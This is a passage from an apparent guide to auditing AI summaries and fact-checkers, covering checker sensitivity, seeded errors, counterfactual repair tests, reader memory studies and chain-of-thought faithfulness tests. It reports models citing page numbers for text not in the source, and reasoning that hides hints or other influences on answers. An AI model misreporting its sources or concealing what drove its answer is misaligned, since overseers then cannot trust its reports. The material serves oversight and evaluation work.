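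Removed content can be especially hard to detect. Nirujan and colleagues trained a small model, Ministral-3B, to find errors deliberately introduced into summaries of fault reports. It correctly identified 95% of additions and 89% of reorderings, but only 38% of removals. They explain that a removal leaves no text to examine. They didn't test reworded content.

In *DIAL-SUMMER*, GPT-5 did much better on missing turns than on changed meaning, which seems to contradict this. But the judges checked for missing turns in reverse, going through the conversation one turn at a time and looking for each in the summary. A missing turn is also easier to notice than a missing clause because it leaves a larger gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 60% with the same method, so starting from the source makes it possible to find omissions but doesn't guarantee that a model will.

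Long sources add another difficulty. *LongNovel* tested checkers on summaries of fiction between about 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long. The summaries contained both natural and seeded errors. At the shortest length, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each had a balanced accuracy of 79%. At the longest, GPT-5.2 scored 74% and DeepSeek 83%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 76% to 67%. With only 100 summaries at that length, the difference between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek could be chance. A majority vote of the three models did no better than DeepSeek alone. Some false alarms were easy to spot because the model proposed a "correction" identical to the original sentence.

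### An audit of 606 flags

Most studies of claim-by-claim checking treat the checker's verdicts as correct, but Masimov and colleagues examined their checker's verdicts by hand. In their system, GPT-5.4 answered cardiology questions from memory, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and checked them against the guidelines. GPT-5.4 never saw the guidelines, so its errors were false statements about them rather than misreadings, but the checker's task was the same as in an audit of summaries.

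Masimov and colleagues ran the system three times with each of four search methods. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 606 claims as contradicting a guideline:

| What the audit found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real error | 284 | 47% |
| A correct claim that the checker misjudged | 235 | 39% |
| A claim that another medical source supports | 50 | 8% |
| A claim from a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

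Many of these flags were repeats, because different runs and search methods picked out the same claim. Of the 160 distinct claims flagged, only 59 (37%) were real errors, and 75 were mistakes by the checker.

Most of the 59 real errors differed only slightly from the guideline. Of these 59, 25 concerned a number such as a threshold or dose, and 14 concerned the logic or strength of a recommendation, for instance "is recommended" where the guideline used "should be considered". To judge such a claim, the checker had to read five short passages and decide whether they applied to the same patients as the claim and whether a difference in wording mattered. Improving the search by splitting tables into single recommendations and searching only the relevant section slightly raised the number of distinct errors caught, from 42 to 47.

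The flags alone couldn't show how many errors the checker had missed, so a practising internist reviewed 100 claims it had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. Five were wrong, including one that gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The sample contained a disproportionate number of claims that a second AI judge had disputed. After adjusting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 450 errors.

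The checker caught 284 errors and missed about 450, which gives a sensitivity of roughly 39% (confidence interval 23% to 75%). It wrongly flagged 322 of roughly 14,100 correct claims, which gives a specificity of almost 98%. Even with that high specificity, about half of the claims it flagged were correct.

The study also tested what happens when a program acts on the flags without a person. GPT-5.4 rewrote each flagged claim, up to three times, until the checker stopped flagging it. This fixed 38 of the 59 distinct errors but turned 15 of the 75 correct claims into errors. Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error. That figure counts only errors the checker still flagged at the end, so it falls whenever a rewrite passes the checker, whether or not the claim is now correct. It also leaves out the estimated 450 errors that the checker missed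 at the start.

### A test with seeded errors

Auditors can measure sensitivity directly by seeding errors, because they then know how many there are to find. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way in autumn 2024, in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*. A researcher had extracted data from documents about health goals in urban planning into a table, and the model had to compare the table with ten of the documents.

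The model described the data in the original table as accurate and suggested small changes, about a quarter of which were potentially useful. Stewart-Evans and colleagues then introduced 39 errors by changing publication years, labelling every policy goal as the same type, swapping columns, swapping rows between documents and inserting random sentences. The model found two of them, a wrong year and a random sentence.

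It also reported that the extraction was correct for the cells with swapped contents, and cited page numbers. It gave page numbers for two of the random sentences as well, though these appeared nowhere in the documents. A page number is therefore poor evidence that a model has looked at the page. Requiring the model to copy out the supporting sentence would have made these wrong answers much easier to expose.

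Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the set-up was demanding because each prompt contained five documents, the table and two sets of instructions, with no step for checking claims one at a time. A newer model that checked each claim separately might do far better. But the researchers had reason to doubt the favourable report on the original table only because they tried the same check on a table they knew was wrong.

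Anyone who installs a checker can test it by taking outputs that an expert has already confirmed, making known changes to some of them and leaving the rest alone. The checker's sensitivity is the share of changes it flags, and its specificity is the share of untouched outputs it passes. Some of the changes should be deletions. Others should copy errors that the audited system has made, because the results in *InFi-Check* suggest that checkers can do much better on artificial errors than on natural ones.

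### Why rare errors cause false alarms

Suppose a system produces 1,000 claims, 2% of which are wrong, and a checker has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct claims | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 80% of the 20 wrong claims, which is 16, and 5% of the 980 correct ones, which is 49. Only 16 of the 65 flags, or about 25%, are real errors. In general, if *p* is the share of wrong claims, *S* the sensitivity and *C* the specificity, then

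share of flags that are real = *pS* / (*pS* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *C*))

A much larger share of the same checker's flags would be correct on a system that made more errors. If 20% of the claims were wrong, it would raise 160 true flags and 40 false ones, so 80% of its flags would be correct. In a test set where half the items contain errors, as in *LongNovel*, the figure would be 94%. An auditor therefore can't assume that flags will be as reliable on a system that makes few mistakes as they were on a benchmark.

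When errors are rare, the share of flags that point to real errors depends more on specificity than on sensitivity. In the example, raising sensitivity to 100% would bring that share to only 29%, while raising specificity to 99% would bring it to 62%.

False alarms also distort the supported share. In the example, 98% of the claims are correct, but the checker passes only 93.5%. If its sensitivity and specificity are known, the auditor can correct for this:

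estimated share of wrong claims = (share flagged + *C* − 1) / (*S* + *C* − 1)

In this example, the corrected error rate is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 2%, which matches the true rate. But when errors are this rare, the correction is very sensitive to small mistakes about the checker's accuracy. An auditor who thought the specificity was 94% instead of 95% would get 0.7%, about a third of the true rate.

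### Combining automatic screening with expert review

In the example, an expert who reads only the flagged claims checks 65 instead of 1,000 and can find 16 of the 20 errors. This is much less work, even though three in four flags are false. To find those errors, the expert has to judge each claim with the relevant part of the source beside it. A reviewer who has just dismissed ten false alarms may dismiss the eleventh flag without reading it, so the auditor could add a few seeded errors to the queue to test the reviewer too.

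A second AI judge can reduce false alarms, but it can also dismiss real errors. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review all 606 flags. It agreed with 383 of them, and 234 of those were real errors, so the share of real errors rose from 47% to 61%. But keeping only the flags it agreed with would have discarded 50 real errors. GPT-5.4 also agreed with 113 of the first checker's 235 mistakes, so two models can make the same mistake. It is safer to use the second opinion to decide which flags the expert reads first.

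The expert also has to look at claims that the checker accepted. Masimov and colleagues recommend sending experts the accepted claims that the second judge disputes, because the internist found errors in 3 of 11 disputed claims and 2 of 89 undisputed ones. This is a good use of an expert's time, but the second judge disputed fewer than 4% of the accepted claims. If the internist's error rates hold for all accepted claims, about two thirds of the missed errors are among the undisputed ones, although an estimate based on five errors is very uncertain. The expert therefore also needs to check a random sample of undisputed claims.

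Running the checker several times can catch more errors. In the cardiology study, a single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 known errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. But each run seems to have started from a new answer to the question, so an error that one run didn't flag may not have been in that run's answer. To find out how much repetition helps when auditing a finished summary, the auditor would have to repeat the check on the same text and count the additional false alarms.

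None of these steps alerts the expert to an omission, because every flag begins with a claim in the output. The reverse check needs to be a separate step in the review. In the drug case, the expert could do it in a minute by writing "effect in patients aged 65 or over" on a list before opening the summary.

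## Testing whether a misreading changed the conclusion

Confirming a misreading doesn't show whether it affected the conclusion. A conclusion *depends* on a misreading, in the counterfactual sense, if the conclusion or its probability would have been different had the system read that part of the source correctly, with everything else fixed.

Probability belongs in the definition because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If P(c | r) is the probability that the system reaches conclusion c from the reading r, and r* is the same reading with the misreading corrected, the size of the dependence is

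P(c | r) − P(c | r*)

"Everything else" means the model version, the prompt, the settings and every other fact the system read. But statements that follow from the misread fact have to change with it. If a summary says that the drug reduced pain by 2.0 points in older patients, "more than in younger ones", correcting the figure to 0.2 makes the comparison false, so the auditor has to remove it.

### The repair test

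The *repair test* measures dependence by correcting the misread fact and deriving the conclusion again. For the summary "reduces pain in adults" and the recommendation to the 72-year-old, the test goes as follows:

1. Save everything that went into the recommendation: the summary, the patient's details, the prompt, the model version and the settings.
2. Write a corrected summary that differs only in the misread part: "reduced pain by 1.8 points in patients under 65 and by 0.2 points in patients aged 65 or over".
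3. Ask for the recommendation many times with each summary, alternating between them so that an unannounced update to the model affects both equally.
4. Count the recommendations and compare the two shares.

Suppose the system recommends the drug in 41 of 50 runs with the faulty summary and in 12 of 50 with the corrected one.

The correction should use the source's own figures in neutral wording. A phrase such as "almost useless at this age" would give the model the conclusion along with the fact. Even a neutral correction makes the summary longer and age more prominent, so it helps to test a third version that has a true but irrelevant sentence of the same length instead of the correction, such as one giving the number of hospitals that took part. If that sentence also lowers the number of recommendations, part of the fall seen with the correction has nothing to do with the corrected fact.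 *The Compliance Trap* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, uses a similar control. It inserts a short passage of helpful or wrong guidance into the agent's context and compares the effect with that of a passage from a different task on the same website.

Rerunning the whole system with an instruction such as "note the results for patients aged 65 or over" doesn't isolate the effect of the misreading. The system writes a new summary, which may differ from the old one in many ways. The instruction also changes what the model attends to, so the model may give the older patients more space and drop something else, such as a side effect. It may also treat the instruction as a hint about the answer, since people rarely point to a passage they think is unimportant. If the recommendations fell to 3 in 50, the auditor couldn't tell how much of the fall came from the figure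 and how much from the instruction. Such a rerun is still a good way to find out whether a permanent instruction to report age groups would prevent the error in future.

The auditor has to make the correction where the error entered. The VA script reread the contract text in its second pass, so correcting only the extracted amount would leave an outdated contract in place wherever the script had supplied one. Some systems read the source and give a verdict in a single step, with no summary to edit. In that case, the auditor can replace the source with a corrected list of facts, but this tests a slightly different system. The auditor can also edit the model's written reasoning, but this is reliable only if that reasoning is faithful.

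A system that works in many steps may also recover from a misreading. *The Compliance Trap* varies whether the agent can see the inserted passage only at the first decision, at every decision, or only after the first few actions. It tests whether the passage changes an action, whether the change persists as the agent sees more, and whether the agent corrects a harmful change. An auditor would therefore let the system run to the end after the repair and compare the final conclusions, because a difference in the next step may have disappeared by then.

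### Why a single rerun proves little

The two shares in the drug case are 82% and 24%, a difference of 58 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 50 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 50) ≈ 0.081

and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 42 to 74 points. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%, gives 39 to 71. On either calculation the recommendation depended heavily on the misreading.

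The system still recommended the drug in about a quarter of the runs where it was given the correct figure, so the recommendation did not depend entirely on the misreading. The system has another fault, perhaps in the prompt, that correcting the summary won't fix.

The auditor may want to know whether the one recommendation this patient received would have been different without the misreading. Out of 100 runs with the faulty summary, about 82 would recommend the drug. If each run were paired with one that makes the same random choices but starts from the corrected summary, about 24 of the corrected runs would recommend it. Even if the faulty run also recommended the drug in all 24 of those pairs, that leaves 58 of the 82 in which the corrected run did not. The chance that this patient's recommendation depended on the misreading is therefore at least 71%, leaving aside sampling error.

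Suppose the auditor had corrected the summary and run the system only once. There is a 24% chance that it would have recommended the drug again, and the auditor would have concluded that the misreading made no difference. A single rerun can also make a trivial error seem to matter. Even with the faulty summary unchanged, the system has an 18% chance of not recommending the drug on the next run. An auditor who had corrected some trivial error before that run would credit the change to the correction.

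Ten runs of each version would give an interval of about 22 to 94 points, which is enough to detect a large effect but not to measure its size precisely. Small effects require far more runs. When both shares are near 50%, measuring the difference to within about 20 points takes 50 runs of each version, and measuring it to within 5 points takes nearly 770. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the answers more repeatable, but it can hide the conclusion's dependence on the misreading, because a misreading that raised the probability of a recommendation from 55% to 95% could leave the most likely answer unchanged.

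All these intervals describe one patient and one summary. To learn how strongly a system's conclusions depend on a type of misreading, the auditor has to repeat the test on many documents. *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a useful example to follow, tests whether preferences stored in an AI assistant's memory lead it to leave out information that a decision requires. Each model gave 200 answers per condition across 100 scenarios, and the study measured how much the share of answers missing a critical item increased relative to a matched control. Its intervals come from resampling whole scenarios, because two answers to the same scenario tend to be similar and so provide less information than two independent answers.

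The share of answers missing a critical item ranged from 6% to 84% across conditions for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only from 3% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. An auditor therefore can't assume that the result of a repair test on one model will hold for the model that replaces it.

### Errors that hide each other

Suppose the system made two errors. It left the result for older patients out of the summary, and it also read the patient's age as 27 instead of 72. Fifty runs of each combination might give these results:

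| Summary | Patient's age | Recommends the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 27 (wrong) | 43 of 50 |
| Corrected | 27 (wrong) | 42 of 50 |
| Faulty | 72 (correct) | 41 of 50 |
| Corrected | 72 (correct) | 12 of 50 |

Correcting only the summary changes almost nothing, because the drug does work for a 27-year-old. Correcting only the age also changes almost nothing, because according to the summary, the drug still works in adults. Together, however, the two errors produced a bad recommendation. The definition therefore has to apply to groups of misreadings as well as single ones. A conclusion depends on a group if correcting every misreading in it changes the conclusion or its probability.

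Errors can also cancel. Suppose a summary gives the reduction in older patients as 2.0 points instead of 0.2, and also wrongly lists bleeding as a side effect of the drug in that group. The system correctly advises against the drug. If a checker catches only the bleeding error and someone corrects it, the drug appears to work well and do no harm, so the system wrongly recommends it. Correcting both errors restores the right advice. An auditor who finds a misreading that changes the conclusion should therefore check the rest of the source before replacing that conclusion.

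Testing every combination of errors soon becomes impractical. Ten errors have 1,024 combinations, which would take 51,200 runs at 50 runs each. The auditor can instead test the original version, a fully corrected version, versions with one error corrected, and versions with one error put back into the fully corrected version. For ten errors, that takes 22 versions and 1,100 runs. Correcting errors one at a time finds those that were necessary for the original conclusion. Putting them back one at a time finds those that were sufficient by themselves, which is how the auditor would catch the two errors in the table. This plan can miss some arrangements, such as three errors of which any two are enough to produce the original conclusion. The fully corrected version then gives a different conclusion, but correcting or putting back any one error makes no difference, so the auditor has to test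 pairs.

With this many comparisons, some differences will appear by chance. If none of ten errors had any effect, at least one of ten independent 95% intervals would still exclude zero about 40% of the time. The auditor should rerun any surprising result before reporting it.

The auditor should treat errors with the same cause as one error and correct them together. If a parser shifted a column in a table, every figure in that column is wrong for the same reason, and correcting only one creates a table that no working parser would have produced. Similarly, if the AI used an outdated contract, replacing the amount but not the dates would describe a contract that never existed.

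### When the conclusion stays the same

A system can misread a source and still reach the right conclusion, but for the wrong reason. Suppose the summary wrongly states that the trial enrolled nobody aged 65 or over, and the system advises against the drug for the 72-year-old because there is no evidence for her age group. After the correction, it still advises against the drug, but because the benefit was only 0.2 points. The reason matters because a doctor who believes that nobody has tested the drug in older people might reasonably try it for a month, while one who knows the result probably wouldn't. The auditor should record such an error and separately test anything else that people will take from the output, including its reasons.

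Correcting a misreading can also leave the conclusion the same but reduce how confident it should be. Suppose a parser adds a zero to every patient count, and the summary describes 700 older patients instead of 70, with the same reduction of 0.2 points. The system advises against the drug either way. But if pain scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and half the older patients received a placebo, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is −0.2 to 0.6 points with 700 patients and −1.0 to 1.4 with 70. If doctors want a reduction of at least 1 point, only the interval for 700 patients rules out a worthwhile benefit. The summary should therefore change "the drug does not help older patients" to "this trial found no clear benefit for older patients".

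A repair test that records only "recommends" or "doesn't recommend" would miss a change in confidence, so the auditor has to compare the stated confidence too. The system may stay just as confident when the corrected patient counts reduce the evidence to a tenth. That would be a fault in how the system weighs evidence, and correcting the counts would not fix it. To detect this fault, the auditor needs an expert's view of what follows from the corrected facts, because the repair test shows only what the system does with them. Whether an error must change the conclusion to count as material depends on the standard in use.

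### When a person draws the conclusion

If a doctor makes the decision after reading the summary, the conclusion also depends on how the doctor uses it. The doctor can't make the same decision afresh 50 times, or forget the faulty summary before reading the correct one. The equivalent of the repair test is an experiment that randomly assigns comparable people to read the source, a correct summary or a faulty summary.

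Suppose 10% of doctors who read the full trial report prescribe the drug for the 72-year-old, compared with 15% of those who read a correct summary and 70% of those who read the faulty one. The misreading accounts for the 55-point difference between the two summaries. The 5-point difference between the report and the correct summary comes from summarising, which shortens the text and changes the emphasis even when the summary is correct.

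An experiment needs a group that reads a correct summary to separate the effect of a misreading from the effect of a shorter, smoother text. UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, describes a study in which people read either a product review or a chatbot's summary of it. The announcement attributes the difference in their choices to a positive slant in the summaries. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that 52.3% would buy the product after reading the original and 83.7% after reading the summary. The announcement's "32% more likely" must refer to percentage points, since 83.7 is 60% more than 52.3. The study shows that summaries can change choices, but comparing these two groups can't show whether a misreading caused the change.

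Testing whether a summary influenced readers requires an experiment, because even sincere readers can misjudge what influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of where AI summaries appear among user reviews, participants mostly ranked the summaries as less influential than the reviews. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful.

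### The memory experiment of September 2026

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether a wrong summary changes what people remember of an event they have seen. They adapted a classic 1978 experiment in which Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of a car accident, then gave some of them false information about a road sign. Those given the false information were later less accurate at recognising the original scene, which psychologists call the *misinformation effect*.

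The new study used two 25-second animated clips made in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up. The junction has a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other.

Sim and colleagues first had AI systems summarise the clips. SmarterArticles' account of the study, *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), names the models as ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each model summarised each clip five times, producing 20 summaries. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral text of at least 300 words, without speculation. Each summary contained 7 to 21 mistakes, and 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

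Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, a Czech report, states that the summaries left out an average of 51.6% of the details that the researchers had classed as central (52.1% for ChatGPT and 51.1% for Gemini). Three of ChatGPT's ten summaries contained a critical inaccuracy, compared with all ten of Gemini's. Seven of ChatGPT's summaries and five of Gemini's added things that were not in the video.

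Twenty summaries of two nearly identical clips, written from one prompt, can't give a general error rate for video summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is also a weak model by the standards of late 2026. In *Remembered as Brief*, it had the highest share of answers missing a critical item, 16% even with a neutral memory, compared with 4% for GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. But the model's weakness can't fully explain the omissions, since ChatGPT left out just as much.

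In the memory test that followed, participants watched one of the clips, and 24 to 48 hours later they read a 21-sentence summary based on ChatGPT's output, one sentence per page. Half read a version with the correct sign and half read a version with the other sign. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the text and others that a human transcriber had. Everyone then answered 12 two-choice questions from their memory of the video. Of the 331 people who finished, 328 passed the attention checks.

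Of the participants who read the correct summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 29 to 48 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Nearly all participants (96.6%) correctly remembered whether the scene took place by day or night, so they hadn't simply forgotten the video.

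Labeling the summary as written by an AI rather than a person made little difference. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*, an Italian report, says that 46.3% of the misled participants answered correctly when they believed an AI had written the summary, compared with 43.4% when they believed a person had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) concludes that the label offered "zero cognitive defense", which is too strong. With about 82 people in each group, the interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +18 points, so the label might still help a little. Trust in AI and familiarity with it also showed no connection with the effect.

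The participants who scored 83.6% had just read the right answer, so their score isn't a measure of people's normal memory, although some reports treat it as one. Without a group that read no summary, we can't tell how much of the 39-point gap comes from the harm done by a false reminder and how much from the help given by a true one. Participants who read the wrong summary scored 44.8%, close to the 50% expected if they had all forgotten the sign and guessed. Their score therefore doesn't establish TecnoAndroid's claim that more than half of them acquired a false memory.

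### From memories to decisions

The study measured whether people's memory of a road sign changed, so it doesn't show how often a wrong summary would lead a police officer to blame the wrong driver, or a court to accept it. Its participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and nothing depended on their answers. They also had to rely on memory, whereas an officer can play the recording again. But many people who act on summaries never saw the source. A doctor who reads only "reduces pain in adults" has no memory of the trial report that could conflict with the summary. The danger for her is not knowing about the missing result, which this experiment did not test.

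The researchers also edited the wrong sign into the misleading summaries rather than using the models' own mistakes. This was necessary for a clean comparison, but the most common serious failure in the 20 summaries was leaving out the collision, and no participant read a summary chosen to test the effect of that omission. A person who saw a car hit someone might notice at once that the summary doesn't mention it. The timing probably also favoured a large effect. According to SmarterArticles, Loftus and colleagues found in 1978 that misleading information had more influence when presented just before the test, as in the new study, than straight after the event.

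An earlier experiment found a much smaller effect. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which 180 people read a news article and then, in four of five groups, read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. NEWSru.co.il's *Диалоги с ИИ способствуют формированию ложных воспоминаний, внедряя в разговоры дезинформацию* reports that people who read a misleading summary had only slightly more false memories than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. People who talked with the misleading chatbot had the most false memories. Each group had only 36 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of summaries. The delay was also much shorter (a brief distracting task instead of a day or two), and people are harder to mislead about an article they have just read.

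Research on police reports comes a little closer to real decisions because it measured judgements as well as memory. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report of it. Errors in the report distorted both their memory and their perceptions of the incident. The two safeguards tested, one of them active review, both gave partial protection. This result is more encouraging than the one for labels, and it suggests that making people do something with a report protects them better than telling them who wrote it.

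To measure the effect on professional decisions, an auditor could give doctors invented cases from their own specialty and ask what they would prescribe. Each case would have three versions, with the source, a correct summary or a faulty summary, and each doctor would see one version at random. The faulty summaries should contain errors that the audited system has actually made. The auditor would need about 75 independent decisions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in prescriptions from 82% to 62%. Giving each doctor several cases would reduce the number of doctors needed, but not proportionally, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. Some of the doctors who receive a summary should also be able to open the source, as they could at work. The auditor could then measure how many open it and how many of those change their decision, which would show how much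 protection human review provides.

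## Testing whether written reasoning reflects how the answer was reached

A repair test takes dozens of runs, and the auditor has to know which misreading to correct. Reading the model's chain of thought looks much quicker. Suppose the system that recommended the drug to the 72-year-old wrote that the trial found the drug reduced pain in adults, and that this patient is an adult. The auditor could see at once which claim to check against the trial report.

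This shortcut rests on an inference with two premises:

1. The reasoning names the passages that the model used, along with anything else that influenced the answer.
2. Those passages determined the answer.

If both premises are true, an auditor can check the answer by checking the cited passages. But suppose the patient's file contains a note that her consultant favours the drug, and the model followed the note without mentioning it. Premise 1 is then false, and the auditor will check the trial report and miss the note that led to the recommendation. Premise 2 is false if the model would have recommended the drug whatever the trial found. In that case, the auditor would learn nothing about the recommendation from checking the passage the model cites.

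Researchers test these premises by changing something and observing what happens to the reasoning or the answer. (Probes and other methods that examine the model's internal computation are a separate kind of evidence.)

| Test | What the experimenter changes | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Adds a suggested answer to the prompt | Premise 1: whether the reasoning names a known influence |
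| Truncation and corruption | Cuts, rewords or falsifies the reasoning | Premise 2: whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all |
| Sentence removal | Deletes one sentence of the reasoning | Premise 2: whether the answer depends on that sentence |
| Changed factor | Alters the fact that the reasoning calls decisive | Premise 2: whether the answer depends on that fact |

### Inserting a hint

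In a *hint test*, the experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so complete written reasoning would mention the hint. The score is the share of these switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

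Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They found that features such as an answer attributed to an authority changed models' answers without being mentioned in the reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor can't assume that a long explanation is complete.

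Young repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The 498 questions came from two standard collections, one of general academic knowledge and one of graduate-level science. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. Young found that a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

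An auditor who can read only the final answer will see fewer signs that a model followed a hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the models' reasoning and their final answers separately for words connected with the hint. Of 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a hint, 55.4% had such a word in the reasoning but not in the answer, 0.5% had one only in the answer, and 11.8% had none in either. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times and never used any of these words in its answer.

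These percentages are rough because the word lists included common terms such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". Reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens may contain one of them by coincidence, while a short answer is less likely to. But coincidence can't easily explain why the share varied from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, since the word lists were the same for both models.

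A model may be less likely to mention a helpful influence in its reasoning than a harmful one. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The influences that matter in an audit may well look helpful. For example, a consultant's note in a patient's file is usually good advice, and a model that follows it may have as little reason to mention it as a junior doctor would.

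Hint tests use exam questions and hints that researchers invented, so their rates don't show how often a model reading real documents fails to mention something that influenced its answer. An auditor can adapt the test to the system being audited. In the drug case, the auditor would add the consultant's note to the files of patients for whom the system had advised against the drug, then count how often the advice changes and, when it does, how often the explanation mentions the note.

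### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported the early tests of premise 2 in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model, long since replaced, and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they collected 100 samples of reasoning, averaging four sentences each.

In the first test, researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with one sentence of reasoning as with all four, the answer was probably settled before the other three. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

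They then planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. One algebra question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally found the right answer, which is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. In the corrupted version, one sentence of the reasoning gave the second figure as 20%. The model continued from there, calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on what the reasoning contained. Planting mistakes ranked the eight sets of questions in nearly the same order as truncation did.

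Two further tests checked whether reasoning improved accuracy through something other than its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so the extra computing time alone didn't help. Accuracy stayed about the same when a model reworded the reasoning, so the benefit didn't come from information hidden in the exact phrasing.

Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, and don't claim that passing shows the reasoning is faithful. Failing doesn't prove that it is unfaithful either, because a model that can immediately answer that ice floats may still write a correct account of why. The researchers also found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, perhaps because they rely less on the written steps.

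*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) is the nearest equivalent for newer models. Mehta gave four models 100 school mathematics problems, asking them once to think step by step and once to give only the number. If the two answers differed, Mehta counted the reasoning as faithful because it had changed the result. By this measure, the reasoning was faithful on 54% of the problems for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. The paper's review of earlier work reverses the finding about larger models.

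These figures partly measure how well each model does arithmetic without writing out its reasoning. A model that gets the right number with and without written reasoning scores zero, even if it followed every written step. Mehta acknowledges that the test can show whether the reasoning was necessary but not whether it caused the answer.

When Mehta sampled five chains of reasoning per problem instead of one, Claude's faithfulness rose from 27% to 89%, which looks like a measurement fault. The experiment scored each chain separately, so sampling more of them shouldn't change the average much. Some results must also have been missing, because Claude's accuracy in that condition was 74.3%, which is impossible with 100 problems. The increase is therefore not good evidence that sampling several answers makes Claude's reasoning more faithful.

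### Removing one sentence at a time

Truncation shows whether the reasoning as a whole matters, but an auditor usually wants to know about one sentence. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested this on 16 large models. They asked each model to reason step by step, split the response into sentences, and ran two checks on every sentence:

- *Necessity*: delete the sentence, show the model the rest and ask for the answer again. The score is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer.
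- *Sufficiency*: show the model that sentence without the others. The score is the share of sentences that produce the original answer by themselves.

One film review in the test read only "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences on why this was negative, and removing any of them did not change its verdict. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote nine sentences, and removing either the one about the repeated "very" or the one about the lack of positive words changed its verdict to positive.

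Basu and Chakraborty treat high necessity and low sufficiency as the sign of faithful reasoning, because each step then contributes something the others don't. The table shows their results for five of the models on film reviews and school mathematics.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98% | 9% | 80% |
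| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 15% | 91% | 5% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17% | 80% | 1% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 36% | 40% | 93% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 2% | 88% | 2% |

Removing a sentence from Claude's written reasoning on 486 medical exam questions changed its answer less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning "decorative" and conclude that most large models produce it. They argue that only models trained by reinforcement learning to reason use the steps they write.

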